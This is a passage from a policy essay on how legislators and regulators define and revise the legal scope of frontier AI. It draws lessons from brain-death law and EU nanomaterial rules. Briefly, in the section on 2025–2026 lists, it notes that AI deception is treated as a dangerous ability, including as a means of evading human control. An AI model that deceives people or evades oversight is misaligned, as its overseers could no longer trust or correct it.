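The wording of the ban is much tighter than anything in Annex XIII. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the requirement that consent be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Joining the five conditions with "and" narrows the exception and so widens the ban. A company that obtained consent but failed any one condition would break the law. It could face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, a penalty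 that an open-ended list could hardly support.

### Lists from 2025 and 2026

Some newer lists are longer than the one in Executive Order 14110. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers four kinds of risk, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Three resemble the order's dangerous abilities, and the fourth is harmful manipulation. The Commission can update the criteria in Annex XIII without a new act of Parliament.

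In the United States, the "precursor characteristics" in Sanders and Casar's bill include the ability to deceive humans. The 2023 executive order also mentioned deception, but only as a means of evading human control and only for large general models. Without such limits, the bill's criterion could cover a program that bluffs at poker.

Other American lists have become shorter. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models as well as those above its compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 removed distilled models and adopted California's wording. This made the two states' laws consistent, but a small model with a large model's skills can again fall outside New York's law.

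President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, focuses on a single ability, skill in cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies were to develop a classified test of this skill, whose results would determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". The agencies can change such a test quickly, and developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen. But developers also cannot work out beforehand whether their models will qualify, though this matters less than it would in a ban because participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary participation could leave gaps. A model that is poor at hacking but good at biology would also not be covered.

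### What a list of the features of life can teach

Biology textbooks often describe living things by a list of features: they consist of cells, use energy, grow, reproduce, respond to their surroundings, keep their internal conditions steady and evolve. Requiring every feature would wrongly exclude mules, which cannot reproduce. Requiring only one would be worse, because crystals grow and would therefore count as living.

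The list works much better as overlapping evidence. A mule has five of the seven features, lacking only reproduction and evolution. A flame arguably has four, since it uses energy, grows, spreads and responds to the wind. A rule that required five would correctly classify the mule as alive and the flame as not alive, though only just. Under such a rule, no single missing feature would be decisive. By contrast, most Viking scientists dismissed a positive test for life on Mars because organic molecules seemed to be absent.

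A legislature could write a rule of this kind for advanced AI that covered any model meeting, say, four of seven precise criteria. The 2023 order would then have covered a model that had too few parameters but met the other conditions. A developer who wanted to avoid the law would have to give up several useful features instead of one. This advantage matters more in law than in biology, because organisms don't change their traits to avoid being classified as alive. Drafters would have to choose criteria that do not all measure the size of the training run, or the count would mean little.

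Requiring a model to meet a minimum number of listed criteria suits a law about generally capable models, but it would be a mistake for abilities that are dangerous on their own. A model that could help anyone start a pandemic might meet only one criterion and would escape a rule that required four. For such abilities, drafters need to make any one criterion sufficient and define each narrowly, because no other criterion will limit which models the rule covers.

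## Who applies and changes the definition

Legislators choose criteria using the evidence available at the time, and in AI that evidence soon goes out of date. People who want to wait for a theory and people who accept working definitions nearly agree that criteria should be open to revision. Cleland wants scientists to revise or drop criteria as evidence comes in. Schoenmakers judges definitions by their results, which makes sense only if people discard the bad ones. On either view, a provisional definition is less risky if someone can correct it. Any scientist with a better argument can propose a correction, but only certain people can change a legal definition.

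### Four ways to change a definition

The most obvious way to change the definition is to amend the statute. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act on 19 November 2025. The amendment took effect about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, whereas the original Act took more than three years. The amendment banned nudification apps but did not change the threshold of 10^25 operations.

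The Commission could change that threshold without a new statute by adopting a delegated act, a rule it writes under a power the existing statute gives it. Article 51, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, provides that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to add benchmarks and indicators as technology changes, but it sets no deadline. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. In April 2026 Bertuzzi described the outdated threshold as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market and still be predictable, and six months later the threshold had not changed.

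Guidelines are easier to change than legislation. The EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models appears only in the Commission's guidelines. These are not binding, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act. The Commission raised the threshold tenfold between its consultation draft and the final text without asking Parliament. It published the final text on 18 July 2025, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the duties began on 2 August, so a company that had relied on the draft had fifteen days to adjust. If a court rejected the Commission's reading of the Act, a company that had followed the guidelines would have used the wrong threshold.

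The U.S. Senate text of S. 2938, the bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, lets the Secretary of Energy propose a rule that redefines "advanced artificial intelligence system", which the bill defines by its 10^26 threshold. The rule takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, so both houses must pass the resolution and the president must sign it, as with any other law. The Secretary's staff would do the technical work, but winning approval would be as hard politically as passing an amendment. The procedure does not cover the bill's definition of artificial superintelligence, which only an ordinary amendment could change.

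| Way of changing the definition | Who has to act | Time | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the EU AI Act | the Commission proposes, then Parliament and the Council adopt | about eight months for the 2026 amendment | one new prohibition, but the 10^25 threshold stayed |
| EU delegated act | the Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | three to six months for objections, after drafting | none to the 10^25 threshold |
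| EU guidelines | the Commission alone | a few months, including a consultation | 10^22 in the draft became 10^23 |
| Rule under S. 2938 | the Secretary of Energy, then both houses of Congress and the president | no deadline | none, since S. 2938 is only a bill |

An EU delegated act takes effect unless the legislature objects, whereas a rule under S. 2938 takes effect only if Congress approves it. Hawley and Blumenthal could not have copied the EU procedure, because it lets the European Parliament block an act by itself, and the Supreme Court held in 1983 that one house of Congress cannot veto an executive decision alone. For a reliable check on an agency's definition, Congress has to require its own approval in advance, so an outdated number stays in force whenever Congress is too busy or divided to approve a new one.

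### What Congress can still give to an agency

Before 2024, an American agency could often revise a definition by reinterpreting the same words. The leading case, *Chevron* (1984), concerned the term "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to let states treat a whole industrial plant as one source, so a plant could add a polluting boiler if it cut pollution elsewhere on the site. The agency had changed its interpretation several times, and the Supreme Court accepted the latest one because it was reasonable.

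In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still consult the agency, and they give its view more weight when it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. An agency that revises its working definition every two years to keep up with AI therefore gives judges a reason to discount each new version.

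The Court said that a statute can expressly give an agency the authority to define a particular term, and it cited two that do. One exempts certain workers who provide "companionship services" from federal labour standards, and leaves the Secretary of Labor to define that term by regulation. The other requires companies to report defects in nuclear facilities that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it. Congress can also tell an agency to fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then checks that the agency stayed within the power Congress gave it and reasoned properly. The handbook by Adams and colleagues goes further than the Court did when it opens by warning that legislators "can no longer confer" the work of defining terms on agencies.

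Congress could therefore add a phrase such as "as defined by regulations of the Secretary" after "frontier model", and the agency could revise the definition as often as the evidence required. *Loper Bright* matters most when Congress leaves a term vague and doesn't say who should make it precise. The FRONTIER Act does this with "designed for generality of output", which it uses without defining a measure.

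### Vague crimes

A ban that can send people to prison for up to 20 years has to meet a stricter standard. American courts strike down a criminal law if it is too vague for people to tell in advance what is illegal, or so vague that police and prosecutors can decide for themselves whom to pursue. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened the sentences of people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court had tried in four earlier cases to work out what this phrase meant, without success.

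The *Johnson* decision does not invalidate every imprecise definition. Judges had been applying the phrase to an imaginary typical version of each crime, and the Court said it saw no general problem with asking a jury to apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. Jurors could similarly examine an actual AI system and decide whether it beat people in most domains. If the system beat people at nearly everything, a prosecutor would have a good answer to a vagueness challenge. But frontier developers constantly work close to the line, and neither version of the Sanders-Casar definition specifies which people or domains to use in the comparison, so a developer could reasonably complain that it had to guess.

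An agency could remove much of the guesswork by publishing the comparison group, the tasks and the margin for ties before anyone started work. The summary by Sanders and Casar lists their proposed agency's duties, such as monitoring frontier systems and supervising the destruction of superintelligence, but does not include redefining superintelligence.

Congress has delegated part of a criminal definition in drug law. In the early 1980s, chemists avoided the list of illegal drugs by slightly altering a molecule, much as a developer might adjust a model to fall outside a statute. Congress responded in 1984 by letting the attorney general add a drug to the list temporarily, after 30 days' notice, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1991, partly because Congress had specified what the attorney general must consider. Because a chemist can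 identify a molecule with a standard test, the comparison supports a short list of prohibited abilities more than a general definition of superintelligence. A new definition also could not criminalise what a company did before the definition took effect.

### The legal definition of death

American legislators had a similar dispute over when a person is dead. Once hospitals had ventilators, a patient's heart could keep beating after the brain had stopped working. Doctors needed to know when they could turn the machine off, and surgeons when they could take organs for transplant. In 1980 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, wrote a short act to make the law the same in every state and to recognise death by loss of brain function (Bernat 2023, *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*). A presidential commission published the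 case for the act in 1981.

Under the act, a person is dead after irreversible loss of circulation and breathing, or of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must decide this "in accordance with accepted medical standards". Most states enacted the act almost word for word, and it has worked without trouble for the great majority of patients. Doctors use the brain criterion in less than half of one per cent of American deaths.

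The trouble came from the word "all". Recent studies found that up to half of patients who meet neurologists' tests for brain death still release enough of a hormone from the base of the brain to keep their kidneys from losing too much water. The American Academy of Neurology considers this inconsequential. But under the plain wording of the statute, these patients still have a brain function and are not dead. The presidential commission had tried to avoid such problems by distinguishing functions a doctor can observe, such as reflexes, from leftover activity in cells, but a doctor can also observe this hormone's effects at the bedside.

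The word "irreversible" caused a second problem. Some transplant teams remove organs soon after the heart stops, when doctors could perhaps restart it but have decided not to try. Alexander Capron, who directed the presidential commission's staff, later told Bernat that they had used "irreversible" and "permanent" interchangeably and meant "permanent".

The science behind the act also changed. According to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, the drafters relied on evidence that the brain keeps the body working as a unit and that the body soon dies without it. Researchers have since learned that a body can live for years after a diagnosis of brain death. Legislators had adopted a definition based on a scientific account that turned out to be wrong, which is close to what people who want to wait for a theory fear. But waiting would have left doctors and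 families without a rule for more than forty years, and philosophers still dispute whether brain death is really death.

The mismatch between the statute and the tests reached the Nevada courts in *In re Guardianship of Hailu* (2015, via Justia). A hospital had declared a patient brain dead and wanted to remove her from life support. The state's Supreme Court sent the case back because it found that the trial judge had not properly considered whether the neurologists' guidelines measured all functions of the entire brain, or whether the medical profession accepted them as its standard.

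The Nevada Legislature amended its law two years later. Its *Assembly Bill No. 424* (2017) requires doctors to follow the Academy's 2010 guidelines for adults, or any later revision that the Academy approves, and a similar document for children. The tests can now change without a legislative vote. But the legislators kept the words "all functions of the person's entire brain", so the statute's definition of death still doesn't match the tests it requires. A family could still cite this difference to challenge a diagnosis.

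Legislators could let a professional body update AI tests in the same way, but it would need to be independent of the companies whose systems are tested. Neurologists gain little from making brain death easier or harder to diagnose, while engineers at an AI company could gain or lose a great deal from a change in the test.

A committee of the Uniform Law Commission began studying how to revise the model act for every state in 2021, and a second committee started drafting in 2022. Members agreed that when good medical practice and the statute diverge, the statute should generally change. One proposal replaced the loss of "all functions" of the brain with permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* objected that a person in a coma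 has brain activity and is alive. Scientific American reports that the commission paused the work indefinitely in autumn 2023 because it feared that states would not widely adopt any revision.

Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), the chair, vice chair and reporter of the drafting committee, observe in *By Statute or by Common Law?* that revising an existing law involves different hurdles from writing the first one. By 2021 more than 100 observers had views on the text, and opponents of brain death had grown from a handful of academics in 1980 to a much larger group. Drafters of AI law who expect to improve a rough definition later should expect the same difficulty, because companies, campaigners and officials will by then have built their plans around it.

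Better science did not make the revision easier either. Committee members had the same hormone studies but disagreed about what they implied, because whether a warm body without consciousness is a dead person is partly a moral question. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues expect disputes about AGI to persist for a similar reason.

Britain has no statutory definition of death, and its doctors and judges rely on loss of brainstem function. Bernat reports that the British and American criteria lead to nearly identical diagnoses, which is evidence that a legal system can manage without a statutory definition. Thumma and colleagues still think a statute is more likely to win broad acceptance. They cite a British case in which the trial court heard from no medical witness who had diagnosed death. A legislature that leaves AGI out of its laws may similarly leave a judge to define it during a lawsuit, though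 only if some other rule depends on the definition.

### Nanomaterials

Materials made of very small particles can be stronger or more reactive than the same substance in larger pieces, and some may be more harmful. EU officials wanted one definition of "nanomaterial" for laws on chemicals, medical devices and other products, so that regulators would know which materials needed extra information and safety checks. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* covers materials in which at least half of the particles have a dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre).

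The Commission admitted that the 100-nanometre line was a convention, and reported its scientific advisers' view that most people used it but that "there is no scientific evidence to support the appropriateness of this value". It deliberately left out any judgement about hazard. It counted particles instead of weighing them because a few large grains could outweigh an enormous number of tiny ones. A single particle one millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion particles of 100 nanometres.

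The requirement of one half was more controversial. The advisers had suggested a threshold of 0.15 per cent of particles, but the Commission said this would cover too many ordinary materials and chose 50 per cent. It allowed individual laws to use a lower figure, down to 1 per cent, where health or other concerns justified it.

The Commission also promised to review the definition by December 2014, but did not finish until June 2022. The European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) describes the problems users had found, including unclear terms and materials that were hard to measure. The new definition covers only solid particles. The old one included three carbon materials by name, although they could be thinner than 1 nanometre, and the new one replaces that list with a general rule about shape. It keeps the 50 per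 cent threshold and drops the option of a lower one, which no EU law that adopted the definition had used. The Commission justified 50 per cent by the custom of naming a material after its main component, and acknowledged that it had found no scientific reason for a different limit.

The 2011 definition was not binding, and the laws that adopted it copied its words instead of referring to the current version, so revising the definition did not update those laws. The Joint Research Centre's *Two certified reference materials for more reliable nanomaterial testing* (2025) notes that REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, and several others still used the 2011 wording three years after the revision. Nevada's phrase about later revisions avoids this problem but lets an outside body change the law's effect.

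The Commission twice tried to change the definition in food law by delegated act. Food producers must write "nano" on the label beside any ingredient that is an engineered nanomaterial. The first attempt would have exempted every food additive on the EU's approved lists, because the Commission thought labels might make shoppers believe long-used additives were new. The European Parliament's *Provision of food information to consumers* records that members rejected it by 402 votes to 258, because additives were the ingredients likely to contain nanomaterials.

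The second attempt, on 14 March 2024, used the same 50 per cent threshold as the first. Parliament rejected it too, on 24 April, by 388 votes to 188, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 111(3)*. The European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on the Commission delegated regulation* (2024) called the threshold arbitrary and noted that the EU's food safety agency had recommended considering a lower one, such as 10 per cent. It also said that the Commission had exceeded its powers, although the food law expressly allowed the Commission to adapt the definition to scientific progress. The AI Act's power is more specific because it mentions the thresholds themselves, but the Commission could meet the same opposition if it tried to raise the 10^25 threshold.

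The Dutch public health institute RIVM (2024) regretted the vote because it left the old, ambiguous definition in force. That definition has no threshold, so officials and companies can disagree about whether an ingredient with 20 per cent tiny particles needs a label. RIVM also doubted that a 10 per cent threshold would protect consumers better, since the food safety agency already checks the risks of tiny particles in new foods and additives even when their share is below 50 per cent. The dispute was therefore mostly about labels, and safety officials could work without waiting for it to end.

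### Objections to easy revision

Companies that cannot stop a law can still try to move its threshold later, through a delegated act or guidelines. These attract much less public interest than a new statute, and the companies they affect are the most likely to read the drafts. Governments lobby too, as France and Germany did for a higher AI threshold. Lobbying doesn't prove that a change is wrong. Companies often know best when a definition covers something harmless, and the Commission's guidelines improved when it dropped unrepresentative university models from its calculations. The two votes in Parliament show that an elected body can stop a change it considers too generous, but its members have to notice the change first.

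Uncertainty about a definition can also cause delays. In its nanomaterials review, the Commission concluded that the prospect of a revision had slowed the adoption of its definition. Officials responsible for food and cosmetics had begun to align their rules with the 2011 version, then stopped in 2014 to wait for the new one. In October 2025 the Nanotechnology Industries Association reported that cosmetics law still had its own definition. An AI company that expects the threshold to rise next year may put off hiring the staff it needs to comply, or postpone a model until the rules are clearer.

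The hardest objection to answer is that officials will raise a threshold whenever companies begin to cross it, because that is when pressure to raise it comes. The exemption for food additives fits this pattern, because it would have removed the label from the products that the labelling rule was most likely to affect. The pressure to raise the EU's AI threshold does too, since Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months. There is also a legitimate argument for raising the EU threshold, because modest start-ups can now afford a run of 10^25 operations. But McCandlish's figures on efficient Claude models support a lower one, and officials who can revise the threshold can follow whichever argument has the stronger backers.

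The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This protects companies from surprise duties but rules out the correction that efficient models seem to require. A better rule would let the department change the threshold in either direction and require it to publish evidence that the change serves the law's purpose. The rule could also apply each new threshold only to training runs that begin, say, six months after publication, so that no project becomes illegal halfway through.

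ANSES (2023), the French food and environmental health agency, instead proposes a broad, uniform definition of nanomaterials based only on size, with separate laws to decide which of them need a label, a test or a permit. Officials would then adjust the duties as they learned about the hazards, without changing the definition. For AI, a broad definition of frontier model could trigger a duty to report, and an agency could add tests or precautions for particular abilities. Lobbyists would have less reason to attack the definition, though they would presumably shift their efforts to the duties. This approach would not help with a ban, because the definition itself would determine what is prohibited.

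Congress could also force itself to reconsider by setting an expiry date. The testing programme in S. 2938 would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress an updated plan for federal oversight every year until then. An expiry date suits a programme that exists to collect evidence, but it would be risky for a ban on superintelligence, because a deadlocked Congress could let the ban lapse just when a company was ready to build a superintelligent system.
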